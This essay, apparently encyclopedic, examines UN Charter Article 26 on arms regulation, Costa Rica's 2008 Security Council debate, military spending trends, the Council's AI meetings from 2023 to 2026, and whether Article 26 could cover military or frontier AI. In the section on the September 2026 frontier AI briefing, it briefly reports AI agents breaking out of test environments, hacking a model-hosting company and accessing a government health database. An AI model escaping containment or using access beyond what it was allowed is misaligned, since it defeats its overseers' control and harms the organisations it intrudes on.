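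Another weakness in the choice of guarantor was the five permanent members' own military spending and arms sales. According to PeaceLink, they spent $725 billion on their forces in 2006, more than half of the world total. Three of them, the United States, Russia and Britain, accounted for about three-quarters of arms transfers to developing countries that year. Urbina wrote that his approach would help developing countries in particular to escape a "vicious armaments race". He did not say which region would determine the ceiling for the United States, whose forces operate in most regions. Governments in Africa or Asia could fairly see his approach as letting the largest spenders and sellers supervise the smallest.

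### Two changes to the Charter's procedure

The Charter requires the Council to submit its plans to the members of the United Nations. Urbina wrote instead that the plans would go to the General Assembly. He wrote in his first paragraph that the Assembly would "consider" them, and in his fifth that it would approve them.

This paraphrase was probably deliberate, because Urbina cited resolution 41 (I) of 1946, in which the Assembly had asked for the plans to come before it. Giving the Assembly a vote would also have appealed to small countries, which make up most of its members, and might have reassured governments that did not want fifteen states to write rules for everyone else.

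But it changes how a plan would take effect. The 1946 resolution left each government to ratify a plan for itself, whereas Urbina mentioned only the Assembly's approval. If the Assembly endorsed a plan by 150 votes to 10, his wording would leave it unclear whether the ten had to comply. They almost certainly would not have to, because the Assembly's general power in this field is to make recommendations. Even so, the wording left supporters of Article 26 with an unnecessary dispute about procedure.

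He also wanted the Council to draw on the Secretariat and the Military Staff Committee, which he called "all too obscure". This would have followed the Charter and given the Council a way to respond to the World Summit's 2005 request that it consider the committee's mandate. Urbina gave the committee no particular task, and a plan based on budget ceilings would have needed accountants and economists at least as much as military officers.

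### Resistance before the debate

Urbina had told the journalists on 4 November that the subject was delicate and was already causing some concern. The concern came mainly from the permanent members, who argued that the Assembly now led on disarmament in practice and that the Council should not be making proposals for regulating armaments at this stage in history. They were right about the Assembly's role, but their second argument amounted to telling the Council not to do what Article 26 requires.

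The Assembly's record weakens the claim that it was already dealing with the matter. It had been passing resolutions on disarmament and development since a conference in 1987, and in October 2008 its First Committee adopted a text that again urged governments to spend what they saved through disarmament on development. Security Council Report judged the results of those twenty years "negligible".

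Like the five permanent members, some Council members from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that had stayed out of both Cold War alliances, hesitated to give the Council a role. The movement had long argued that disarmament talks belonged in the widest and most representative body available. These governments stood to gain the most from Urbina's resource argument, but several distrusted the Council more than they disliked the cost of their armies.

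Their hesitation mattered because of the voting rules. Costa Rica could have asked for something small, such as a working group to study the question. That is arguably a procedural decision, which needs nine votes and can't be vetoed. But if all five permanent members had abstained, Costa Rica would have needed nine of the ten elected members. Six of those ten belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, and any two of the six could have defeated the proposal by withholding their votes.

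Costa Rica sought a presidential statement instead, which all fifteen members had to accept. This improved its chance of getting some text but made a demanding text much less likely.

Before the meeting, Security Council Report listed the Council's options. The Council could take no action, or it could adopt a text that acknowledged the problem but concentrated on strengthening collective security, perhaps by encouraging regional arms agreements and offering to guarantee them. It could consider whether Article 26 still made sense and refer it to the long-running talks on Council reform. It could ask the Assembly to work harder, or it could commit itself to a fuller debate in 2009. None of the options was to draft a plan. Independent observers who thought the Council had failed in its duty did not consider a plan realistic.

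They also noticed some confusion about the purpose of the debate. Some members thought it was about making states feel safe enough to spend less on arms, while others saw a chance to discuss disarmament talks already under way. Nine days was not long to sort this out, and Urbina's paper had encouraged both readings by presenting arms regulation as only one element of a much broader design.

### The debate of 19 November

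Arias presided over the debate himself. AFP's *Unarmed Costa Rica urges global military cuts* (2008) reported the most quoted line of his speech, in which he called Article 26 "a dead letter in the vast cemetery of intentions for world peace". He said the "perverse logic" that leads a poor country to spend heavily on its army at the expense of its people was a threat to international security as well as a domestic mistake.

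He asked for a gradual reduction in military spending, especially in developing countries. He said that Costa Rica was not demanding the abolition of all armies, or even a drastic cut in the $3.3 billion that the world was spending on its military every day. He also conceded that the Council could not decide how much a state spends on its military.

That concession was sensible and probably a correct reading of Article 26, but it gave the other members little to dispute or act on. If the Council could not set spending and Costa Rica was not asking it to draft anything by a particular date, a government could praise the speech without agreeing to any change.

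Arias's practical proposals did not depend on Article 26 either. The first was the Costa Rica Consensus, an idea he had promoted since 2006, under which creditors and donors would give debt relief and aid to developing countries that spent more on their people than on their armed forces. It would reward countries for cutting their military budgets, whereas Urbina's paper offered them protection. Rich governments could have started on it without a Council decision, but they mostly did not. One difficulty is that a country with a dangerous neighbour would qualify for less aid however well it was governed.

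Arias's second proposal was the Arms Trade Treaty. He told the Council that there were 640 million small arms and light weapons worldwide, and that these had proved deadlier than nuclear weapons. By his figures, civilians held 74 per cent of them. Controls on sales might reduce civilian stocks over time, but ceilings on military budgets would hardly affect them. Arias had moved from one problem to another, which often happened in discussions of Article 26 because the article says so little about what a plan should contain.

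Indonesia gave the clearest warning from the developing countries, insisting that the Council should not legislate. The worry was understandable, because resolution 1540 had imposed general duties on every state four years earlier. It is a weaker objection to Article 26 itself, because a plan that governments are free to refuse is not legislation. Such a plan resembles the negotiated treaties that critics of resolution 1540 had said they preferred. But Urbina had written about the Council as a guarantor of compliance and about "firmer enforcement" of treaties, so Indonesia had reason to wonder whether a plan would stay voluntary once the Council had adopted it.

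The most practical suggestion came from Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, who, according to PNND, urged governments to support new measures to make military spending more open, as steps towards confidence and later disarmament. France had also wanted to start with openness in 1948, but with inspectors. When Ban made his appeal, governments still reported their military budgets to the UN voluntarily.

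### What the Council agreed to

All five permanent members had to accept every phrase of the presidential statement, S/PRST/2008/43. It repeats the "least diversion" wording of Article 26 almost exactly and treats the regulation and reduction of armaments as important for peace. In it, the Council expresses concern at "increasing global military expenditure" and urges states to "devote as many resources as possible to economic and social development".

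In what looks like its strongest sentence, the Council stressed the importance of "appropriate levels of military expenditure", with the aim of "undiminished security for all at the lowest appropriate level of armaments". Most of this wording came from the Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament, which had set the objective of undiminished security at the lowest *possible* level of armaments. Changing "possible" to "appropriate" weakened it, because whether a country could manage with less can at least be argued on the facts, while each government decides for itself what is appropriate. Every government could therefore say it already complied when the Council issued the sentence.

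The only article on the Council's powers that the statement cites by number is Article 25, on carrying out the Council's decisions. That citation adds no weight to the passages on spending, because they contain no decisions. The statement does not name Article 26. It contains no request to draft a plan, sets no deadline and does not make the Council a guarantor of any regional agreement.

Costa Rica had called the meeting to discuss Article 26, so leaving out the article's number was almost certainly deliberate. Governments commit themselves to very little by endorsing the aim of spending less on weapons, and most were content to repeat it. The duty in Article 26 falls on the Council alone, and a text that named it would have raised the question of when the Council meant to start.

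Urbina told reporters afterwards that he was happy the Council had "retaken Article 26" after almost sixty years. He added that the Council was urging countries to invest in development, which was not its usual language. He was right, as the Council rarely comments on how governments divide their budgets. The statement also went further than the one of January 1992, which had used none of Article 26's wording about resources. Getting fifteen governments to express concern about military spending in a month was a respectable achievement for a country of about four and a half million people with no army and no veto.

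The claim about Article 26 is much harder to accept. The article's main clause gives the Council the job of formulating plans, and the Council had agreed only with its introduction. The result also fell short of what Urbina had requested in his own paper, which was for the Council to begin considering "concrete and actionable proposals". The text was not a resolution, although AFP called it a non-binding one, and it did not oblige later Councils to do anything.

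### Borrowed words in later treaties

PNND took the statement to mean that the Council would keep considering the issue, and Costa Rica remained a member until the end of 2009. But the Council never held a second debate on Article 26. Arias returned in September 2009 for the summit on nuclear weapons chaired by Barack Obama, which again dealt with one class of weapons rather than the general level of armaments or their cost.

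Article 26 has had more success in treaty preambles. PeaceLink points out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 used the article's opening words. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 recalled the article by number, which the Council had avoided doing five years earlier. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 repeated the phrase about "least diversion", and a Costa Rican diplomat, Elayne Whyte Gómez, chaired its negotiations. All three treaties were negotiated outside the Council, and they adopted the purpose of Article 26 without its mechanism of Council planning.

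The Arms Trade Treaty, which entered into force in December 2014, is the nearest thing to a success for what Arias asked of the Council that day. Member governments must refuse to export weapons if they know the buyer would use them for genocide or certain other grave crimes, and they must assess the risk of serious abuses before approving other exports. The treaty regulates the transfer of arms, which is only one part of what the drafters of Article 26 had in mind, and does not limit how many weapons a country may own, make or buy for its own forces. China, France and Britain are parties to it. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and Russia has done neither.

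Costa Rica had presented the treaty and the revival of Article 26 as parts of the same effort. They fared differently partly because of the voting rules. When three states blocked consensus on the treaty, its supporters could take it to the Assembly, and willing states could join without the others. An Article 26 plan can't bypass the Council in this way, because the Charter gives only the Council the job of drafting it.

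### Campaigners, secretaries-general and the official record

Article 26 has kept a small following outside governments. In an essay for PeaceLink from about the time of the Costa Rican debate, Acheson proposed that civil society and friendly governments demand a progress report from the Council, ask the UN's lawyers and disarmament officials to explain within a year how Article 26 could work, and announce that the Assembly would evaluate the Council's performance. Acheson hoped that states blocking a plan would face the kind of disapproval that had led some countries to observe most of the landmine treaty without joining it.

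These steps require little effort, and the Assembly could take most of them by majority vote. They might at least have produced a legal opinion on what the Council owes its members. Shame seems less promising here than it was against landmines, because campaigners could show photographs of people maimed by mines, while a failure to formulate plans has no identifiable victims. Armies could also replace mines with other weapons.

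Acheson also mentioned a draft from the Arms Reduction Coalition. Under it, all UN members would make a binding promise to cut the resources they devote to armaments by an agreed percentage each year. The plan is as simple as the Soviet proposal of 1948 to cut forces by a third, and has the same flaw of preserving existing advantages. Annual steps would be safer than a single large cut because a government could stop if its rivals cheated, though it would still need to detect the cheating.

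UN officials still treat Article 26 as a live part of the Charter. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs gives the 2008 debate a prominent place in its account of disarmament in the Council. The Secretariat also keeps a record of Council practice that notes when members refer to particular articles, and Article 26 falls under the chapter *Functions and powers of the Security Council* (2018). That edition covers 2012 and 2013, so it appeared more than four years after the events it describes. Article 26 has no plan, committee or budget attached to it, so there is little to record beyond mentions in speeches.

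Secretary-General António Guterres took up the issue behind Article 26 several times. His 2018 disarmament agenda called for arms control to play a larger part in preventing conflict, as Gill recounts, and *A New Agenda for Peace* in 2023 asked states to reduce military spending. At a UN summit in September 2024, governments adopted the Pact for the Future and requested an analysis of how rising military budgets affected development. Guterres published the analysis in September 2025 as *The Security We Need*.

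The report revived Costa Rica's resource argument with much larger numbers. It put military spending in 2024 at $2.7 trillion and warned that it could reach $6.6 trillion by 2035. Spending was clearly rising, but the 2035 projection deserves some caution because it depends on how long the present rate of increase lasts. The report recommended diplomacy, openness about budgets and money for development, which was close to what Ban had suggested in 2008. It also had the same limitation: a secretary-general can publish figures and appeal to governments but has no power to write the plans Article 26 calls for.

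In 2026, Gill suggested that Council members hold open debates on conventional arms control as a subject in its own right, which might lead to a resolution, a statement or a working group. He also recommended that newly elected members consider the subject when they set priorities for their two-year terms. This is roughly what Costa Rica did in 2008. Gill's main recommendations are about using embargoes, ceasefires and weapons management better in particular conflicts, and do not include a general plan for regulating armaments. Anyone who wants the Council to use arms control more can make a good case without Article 26, and that case is easier to win because it places no demands on the permanent members' own forces.

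### Military spending since 2007

When Costa Rica called its debate, the latest estimate of world military spending, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), was $1,339 billion for 2007. Spending had risen by 45 per cent in real terms over the previous decade. SIPRI's estimate for 2024 was $2,718 billion. The table's regional figures for 2007 are SIPRI figures as cited by Security Council Report, and those for 2024 come directly from SIPRI.

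| Region | 2007, billions of dollars | 2024, billions of dollars | Share of world total, 2007 | Share of world total, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 640 | 1,100 | 48% | 40% |
| Europe | 370 | 693 | 28% | 25% |
| Asia and Oceania | 219 | 629 | 16% | 23% |
| Middle East | 91.5 | 243 | 7% | 9% |
| Africa | 18.5 | 52 | 1% | 2% |
| World | 1,339 | 2,718 | 100% | 100% |

Neither total is adjusted for inflation, so the apparent doubling overstates the change. American consumer prices rose by about half between 2007 and 2024, which would make the 2007 total worth roughly $2,030 billion in 2024 dollars and the real increase about a third. This conversion is rough, because most governments do not pay their soldiers in dollars and exchange rates moved a good deal over the period. SIPRI, adjusting for inflation, calculated that spending rose by 9.4 per cent in 2024 alone, the steepest rise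 since at least the end of the Cold War.

Spending grew fastest in the regions where Arias had most wanted restraint. In unadjusted dollars, it nearly tripled in Asia and Oceania, Africa and the Middle East, while it rose by less than 90 per cent in Europe and the Americas. China, which accounts for much of the Asian increase, is not the kind of poor country Arias had in mind. Africa's spending started from a very low base, but it also rose in several countries that were short of money for schools and hospitals.

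As a share of world output, however, military spending was 2.5 per cent in both 2007 and 2024. This is arguably the fairest measure for an article about the "diversion" of resources, and by it governments were diverting no more in 2024 than when Arias spoke. But even a smaller share can buy more weapons when the world is richer, and people living near those weapons will care more about them than about the share of output spent.

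In between, the share fell to a little over 2 per cent in the late 2010s, then rose again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when European governments stopped feeling safe. The fall was worth several hundred billion dollars a year, many times the $72 billion that Urbina had hoped to find. It happened without a regional ceiling or a guarantor, because economies grew faster than military budgets.

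## The Security Council and AI, 2023 to 2026

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence on 18 July 2023. By the end of November 2026 its members had met on the subject at least nine times, formally or informally, but had not agreed on any rules for it. The meetings are still good evidence of what governments want, because each government had a chance to say whether the Council should regulate a technology that armies were already using, leave it to the General Assembly, or leave it unregulated.

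Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists most of the early meetings. Two of them were Arria-formula meetings, which are informal discussions that any member can convene and that cannot make decisions.

| Date | Type of meeting and organiser | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Formal meeting, United Kingdom | AI and international security |
| December 2023 | Arria formula, Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Hate speech and disinformation |
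| 19 December 2024 | Formal meeting, United States | AI and international security |
| 4 April 2025 | Arria formula, Greece, France and South Korea | Responses to military AI |
| 24 September 2025 | Open debate, South Korea | AI and international security |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal interactive dialogue | AI in preventing and resolving conflict |
| 23 September 2026 | Ministerial briefing, France | Risks from frontier AI |
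| 18 November 2026 | First meeting of an informal expert group | Technology, peace and security |
| 24 November 2026 | Open debate, Latvia | Resolving conflict amid rapid technological change |

### The first three debates

Britain used its presidency to call the 2023 meeting. There, Secretary-General António Guterres supported a new UN body for AI and asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapons that work without human control. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher who briefed the members, suggested that the Council consider setting up its own working group.

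Several governments were wary of giving the Council that much to do. Brazil, then an elected member, argued that AI was mainly a civilian technology and that the General Assembly, where every country has a seat, was better suited to a long discussion. Russia doubted that the Council should discuss AI at all and preferred specialist forums. China wanted the UN to have the central role in setting principles but left open which part of the UN it meant.

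The United States organised the second formal meeting in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The UN Security Council held both this meeting and the 2025 debate under "Maintenance of international peace and security", a general agenda item for subjects that have no item of their own. AI therefore comes up when the member holding the monthly presidency chooses it, and the following month's president can drop it.

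The informal meeting of April 2025 came closest to the subject of Article 26, though its organisers had chosen a format that could not produce a plan. According to the United Nations' *Arria formula meeting organized by Greece, France and the Republic of Korea*, they asked how the UN, including the Council, could respond to existing initiatives on the responsible use of AI. They mentioned regulation, non-proliferation and preventing the diversion of military AI. In arms control, diversion means weapons reaching someone other than the approved buyer. Diplomats use all three terms for missiles and rifles, so the organisers were treating AI as something like an armament.

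South Korea's open debate that September drew so many speakers that the Council had to resume it twice. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* describes its aim as letting states exchange views on subjects that included AI-enabled weapons and the systems that help commanders make decisions. The United States had put AI on the Council's programme the previous December, but its position had since changed completely. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

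### The statement of 31 December 2025

At the end of 2025, some members of the Security Council put their views in writing, in a text that was not a statement by the Council itself. Slovenia initiated it on the last day of its two-year term, and France, Denmark and Greece supported it, according to a January 2026 analysis by the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington.

That makes it a joint statement by four governments, not a presidential statement or a resolution. It has no legal force and does not commit the other eleven members to anything. France was the only permanent member to join.

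In it, the four governments recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security and pledged to "remain seized" of what AI means for that responsibility. Council resolutions usually end with that phrase, but four members cannot keep a subject before the Council by themselves. They also said that any use of AI must comply with international law, including the laws of war and human rights law.

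The four governments took no position on who should govern AI. Stimson sees this as an advantage because interested members can now follow AI's effects on security without first settling who has jurisdiction. That may be so, but these four were among the governments most interested in the subject, and they needed no one else's agreement. If even they did not want to claim a regulatory role for the Council, all fifteen members would probably agree to less.

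### Frontier AI reaches the Council

On 2 September 2026, Council members held an informal interactive dialogue, a private meeting outside the formal chamber, on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. They discussed AI as a tool for the UN's own work, a less controversial subject than regulating other people's AI. Regulation was already causing trouble in the Council's work on terrorism. Before the Council marked the 25th anniversary of the September 2001 attacks, members reportedly had tense talks over how a presidential statement on terrorism should refer to new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a page republished from the UN's news service.

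On 23 September, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a briefing on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the first Council meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. In July, autonomous agents built by OpenAI had already broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

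Four people from outside government addressed the members: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what three of them wanted. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building ways for states to check what frontier models can do.

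*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), an Associated Press report, described the executives as pleading with the UN to regulate their technology. Governments could, however, adopt nearly everything on the executives' list through a treaty, a technical agency or an agreement among a few countries. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons fits the Council best, since the Council required every state in 2004 to outlaw private work on such weapons.

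### What the permanent members want

France has gone furthest towards giving the Council a role. At the September briefing, it argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Center on International Cooperation points out that this reasoning would bring AI within the Council's purview. Barrot also urged governments to write rules together within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI. He made a case for the Council to deal with the danger, but the rules he described could come from any part of the UN.

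Britain wants international rules but is seeking them outside the Council. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that it could not ignore the companies' warnings "because they are right". He then said that Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and seek a single set of global standards there. The G20 is a sensible choice because it includes all five permanent members, as well as India, Brazil and other countries with a large stake in AI. The choice also suggests that Britain, which first brought AI to the Council, does not expect the Council to write the standards.

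The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework, which puts it at odds with Washington. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called in the Council for solidarity and cooperation and for giving equal weight to development and security, according to 尚 and 谭's report for China's state news agency, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). The "UN framework" includes the General Assembly, where China has many allies among developing countries and no rule can bind it. Beijing can therefore support a UN role in overseeing AI without supporting a Security Council plan.

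Russia's position has changed little since 2023. According to 尚 and 谭, its deputy ambassador said in September 2026 that reducing the risks of AI starts with keeping humans in control of it. He added that each state should decide on those controls itself, and that any international dialogue should be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus. A consensus rule would let Russia block decisions in any forum that took up the subject, as its veto does in the Security Council.

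The United States rejected the idea most bluntly. Kratsios told the same meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that worries about control were no reason to pause development. According to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish-language report, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he also rejected any "globalist" system to control superintelligence and wanted countries to build their own ability to understand and use the technology.

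Washington's objection differs from the one the permanent members made to Costa Rica in 2008, when they argued that disarmament belonged to the Assembly. Washington now opposes control of AI by any international body, so moving the work from the Council to the Assembly would not satisfy it. But it does not refuse every agreement, as the Center on International Cooperation also reports a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. A government that leads in a technology can reasonably prefer negotiating terms with its one close rival to accepting a plan that fourteen other Council members have amended.

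### Elected members and developing countries

Most of the Council's activity on AI has come from elected members, particularly European ones and South Korea. Albania, Slovenia, Greece, Denmark and Latvia have all sponsored a meeting or a statement. Elected members have been much better at getting the Council to discuss AI than at proposing what it should do, partly because each may hold the presidency only once or twice in its two-year term. That is enough time to organise a debate but rarely enough to negotiate a resolution against a permanent member's opposition.

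Developing countries have often had a different worry, that they will be left behind while a few rich countries develop the technology and write its rules. According to Stimson, they raised this repeatedly in the September 2025 debate. These countries would gain from a Council plan that limited the weapons of stronger states, but they could lose if the same plan restricted access to the chips and models they want for their hospitals and farms.

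India took a similarly mixed position on 24 November 2026, when it spoke in Latvia's debate as a non-member of the Council. Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reports that India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, called for human oversight of AI in war and said that AI tools and satellite images could help the UN anticipate crises. The first is a standard for how armies should behave, and the second is a suggestion for the UN's own work. Neither requires the Council to legislate, a role India had objected to in 2004.

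Wider interest in AI is concentrated in the General Assembly. During its high-level week in September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Most of those governments have no seat on the Council and will not have one for years, so they have reason to want the rules made in a body where they vote.

### No reported mention of Article 26

In published accounts of these meetings, no delegate cites Article 26 and no government asks the Council for a plan to regulate AI under it. Someone may have mentioned the article in passing, since the 2025 debate alone had dozens of speakers. Governments that want the Council involved have relied on its general responsibility for peace and security, as the four sponsors did in December 2025.

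Guterres came close to the idea in November 2026, when he told the Council's members that they had "a special duty" to keep competition over emerging technologies from destabilising international peace, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). He added that "killer robots must have no place in our future". Article 26 contains a much more specific duty that would have suited his argument.

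Diplomats may have left Article 26 out for several reasons. Invoking it requires arguing that AI is an armament, which is debatable for an autonomous drone's software and more so for a chatbot. That argument could also alarm countries that want civilian AI and fear export controls. In 2008, Council members removed the article's number even from a statement that Costa Rica had sought in order to revive the article. Reopening that dispute would do little to help fifteen governments agree on AI.

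### What the Assembly and Geneva are doing instead

The General Assembly has moved faster than the Council and has divided the subject among separate processes. In August 2025 it created the scientific panel that Bengio now co-chairs and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which deal with civilian AI. At the dialogue's first session, the day after South Korea's debate in the Council, delegates discussed the social, economic and scientific effects of AI but not its military uses, according to the Arms Control Association.

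The General Assembly has addressed military AI in a separate series of resolutions. In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, it affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. Russia and North Korea voted against it. A year later, in resolution 80/58, the Assembly arranged an informal exchange, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. The exchange was not a negotiation, so governments could compare their positions without committing to limits.

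Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, come under the 1980 convention on conventional weapons. Its parties had been discussing them for thirteen years when they met in Geneva in November 2026. Around 100 countries pushed for negotiations on a legally binding instrument but did not get them. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments agreed on 21 November that experts should spend up to two years drawing up international rules, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

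The Science Diplomat called the result an advance, while a headline on Global Issues called it a dead end. After thirteen years, a mandate to draft rules with a deadline is progress. But Guterres had asked the Council in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, and at the end of 2026 governments still had not decided whether they wanted one.

The Geneva decision also weakens the case for an Article 26 plan, at least for now. The experts have roughly the job that Article 26 gives the Council, though only for one type of weapon, and their forum includes many more countries than the Council. Until they finish, a permanent member that opposes a Council plan can argue that it would duplicate their work, and many developing countries would probably agree.

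### What the Council lacks

Two research groups examined the Council's handling of technology in 2026 and reached similar conclusions. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (March 2026) described the Council's engagement as "limited, fragmented, and politically contested". It noted that new technologies already affect much of the Council's work, including sanctions, peacekeeping, counter-terrorism and the protection of civilians, and recommended that members deal with them more systematically within the Council's present mandate and alongside the wider UN's efforts.

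In September, the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* identified more specific gaps. The Council has no regular access to technical expertise on AI risks and does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries. Its investigators struggle to establish who is responsible for an attack involving AI, since the system may be opaque and a private company may have built it. Members have barely considered when AI could amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39, and the Council has been slower than the rest of the UN to use AI in its own work.

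All five gaps concern a Council that reacts to conflicts. To write general rules for armaments, the Council would also need, for example, an inventory of military AI systems and a way to check it. No member has proposed either. The paper addresses regulation briefly and predicts that the permanent members that are developing military AI will resist it. It suggests that the Council start with the less contested subjects of prevention and peace operations, as the dialogue of 2 September had done.

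The Center on International Cooperation argues that a dedicated subsidiary body or agenda item would need more consensus among the permanent members than exists today. The legal obstacle may be lower, because the permanent members arguably cannot veto the creation of such a body. But the Council's subsidiary bodies normally work by consensus, and one that the United States refused to help could do little, since American companies build many of the leading models. The Center's judgement therefore seems right in practice, even if there were enough votes to create the body.

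The paper's view of the debates themselves is more hopeful. It argues that when governments repeat an idea such as "meaningful human control" in the Council, in Assembly resolutions and in UN reports, they help build customary international law, which consists of what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. This could happen over a long period. But speeches are weak evidence of custom when armies act differently, and the practice of the countries with the most advanced military AI matters most.

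Council members have since set up an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November 2026. Such groups let diplomats question specialists and exchange views before formal meetings, but they cannot adopt decisions for the Council. Members interested in climate change set up a similar group in 2020. In December 2021, Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution to make climate risks a regular part of the Council's work on conflict. Twelve members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it.

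## Whether Article 26 could legally cover military or frontier AI

A government that asked the Security Council for an AI plan under Article 26 would first face legal objections that AI may not be an armament and that the power, which the Council last tried to use in 1949, may no longer exist. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has never ruled on the article. But its rulings on how to read old words in long-lived treaties, and on what the Council can do when part of the Charter has failed, settle some of the objections and narrow the rest.

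### What counts as an armament

Lawyers interpret treaties by the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which courts also apply to older treaties such as the Charter. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and considers how the parties have applied them since. Interpreters use drafting records mainly to confirm the result or resolve a doubt, and the records for Article 26 contain almost nothing on the question.

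In 1945 "armaments" ordinarily meant weapons and the equipment of armed forces. Article 26 aims to limit the diversion of "human" as well as economic resources to armaments, which suggests that the word covers the whole activity of arming and not just the hardware. But in 1946 the General Assembly wrote of "armaments and armed forces" as if they were separate things, which suggests a narrower meaning. Neither phrase settles whether "armaments" includes software.

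The Charter dates from 1945, but the meaning of "armaments" may not be fixed as of that date. In 2009 the International Court of Justice decided a dispute over an 1858 treaty that let Costa Rica navigate a Nicaraguan river for purposes of commerce. Nicaragua argued that this covered only trade in goods, but the Court held that it also covered carrying tourists. The Court presumed that governments that put a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration expect its meaning to change. The same reasoning could apply to "armaments", which is a generic term in a treaty with no end date.

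The founding governments also used the word this way, and within months they were applying it to the atomic bomb. In resolution 41 (I), the UN General Assembly anticipated weapons that might become adaptable to mass destruction "in the future" and called for international control of "other modern scientific discoveries" as well as atomic energy.

But the word "commerce" could cover carrying tourists only because that is a new form of commerce. Article 26 could likewise cover an AI system only if the system is a new form of armament, and being dangerous is not enough to make it one.

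An autonomous weapon easily qualifies as an armament under Article 26. A drone that picks its own target still carries explosives, and its software is as much a part of the weapon as the fuse. The stronger objection is that many of the rules governments want would require a person to approve each attack. That would regulate how soldiers use weapons, which is a matter for the laws of war. A drafter could avoid this problem by regulating the equipment instead, for instance by prohibiting states from making or buying weapons that lack a working way for a person to stop an attack.

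A military targeting system is a less clear case. A program that sifts intelligence reports and gives a commander a ranked list of buildings to bomb destroys nothing by itself, and one could compare it to a staff officer or a map. The UN's arms register covers tanks, warships and other large items and has no category for software. But exporting countries have long included fire-control equipment and specially designed military software in their lists of controlled munitions.

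The General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain, which came through its disarmament committee, gives some further support. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed it, and it passed by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The vote suggests that most governments see military AI as a proper subject for arms control, though it does not amount to an agreement that a targeting program is an armament. The sensible way to draw the line is by purpose, so that a program an army builds or adapts to direct its weapons is probably an armament, while one that schedules its lorries is not.

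### The civilian model

A company might sell access to a general-purpose model that writes software and tutors students. If the model's safeguards fail, it could also help someone produce a dangerous virus or break into a power company's network. The best argument for calling the model an armament is that it could cause more harm than most weapons, and that states cannot control the weapons it helps people make without controlling the model.

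The ordinary meaning of "armament" counts against treating a model as one because somebody might misuse it, since the same reasoning would cover a microbiology textbook or a machine that makes DNA. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this difficulty by looking at purpose. Under it, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds only a type and quantity suited to that use. By that test, a model sold to schools and hospitals is not a weapon, but a version that a military laboratory trained to design pathogens might be.

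Governments have also kept the two subjects apart. In its first resolution on AI, in March 2024, the General Assembly called on states and others not to use systems that pose undue risks to human rights, as *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) recounts. The resolution covers only non-military AI. Examples of states describing an ordinary commercial model as an armament are hard to find.

A civilian frontier model is not an armament, but Article 26 could still partly reach it, because the Council's task is to plan "a system for the regulation of armaments", and such a system can include rules about things that are not armaments. The American plan of 1946 covered uranium mines for this reason, although they were not weapons. The precedent is imperfect, since the Atomic Energy Commission got its mandate from the General Assembly and not from Article 26, but the same reasoning applies.

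On this reading, a plan could require companies to test new models for their ability to help with biological weapons, because the aim would be to keep a weapon out of people's hands. The same argument would support some rules on cyberattacks, although governments have not settled whether malicious code is itself a weapon. It would not support rules on disinformation or unemployment, and it would not easily cover the loss of human control over a model that nobody built or used as a weapon, even though that was one of the main dangers behind the Council's meeting of September 2026.

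### The 1948 definition

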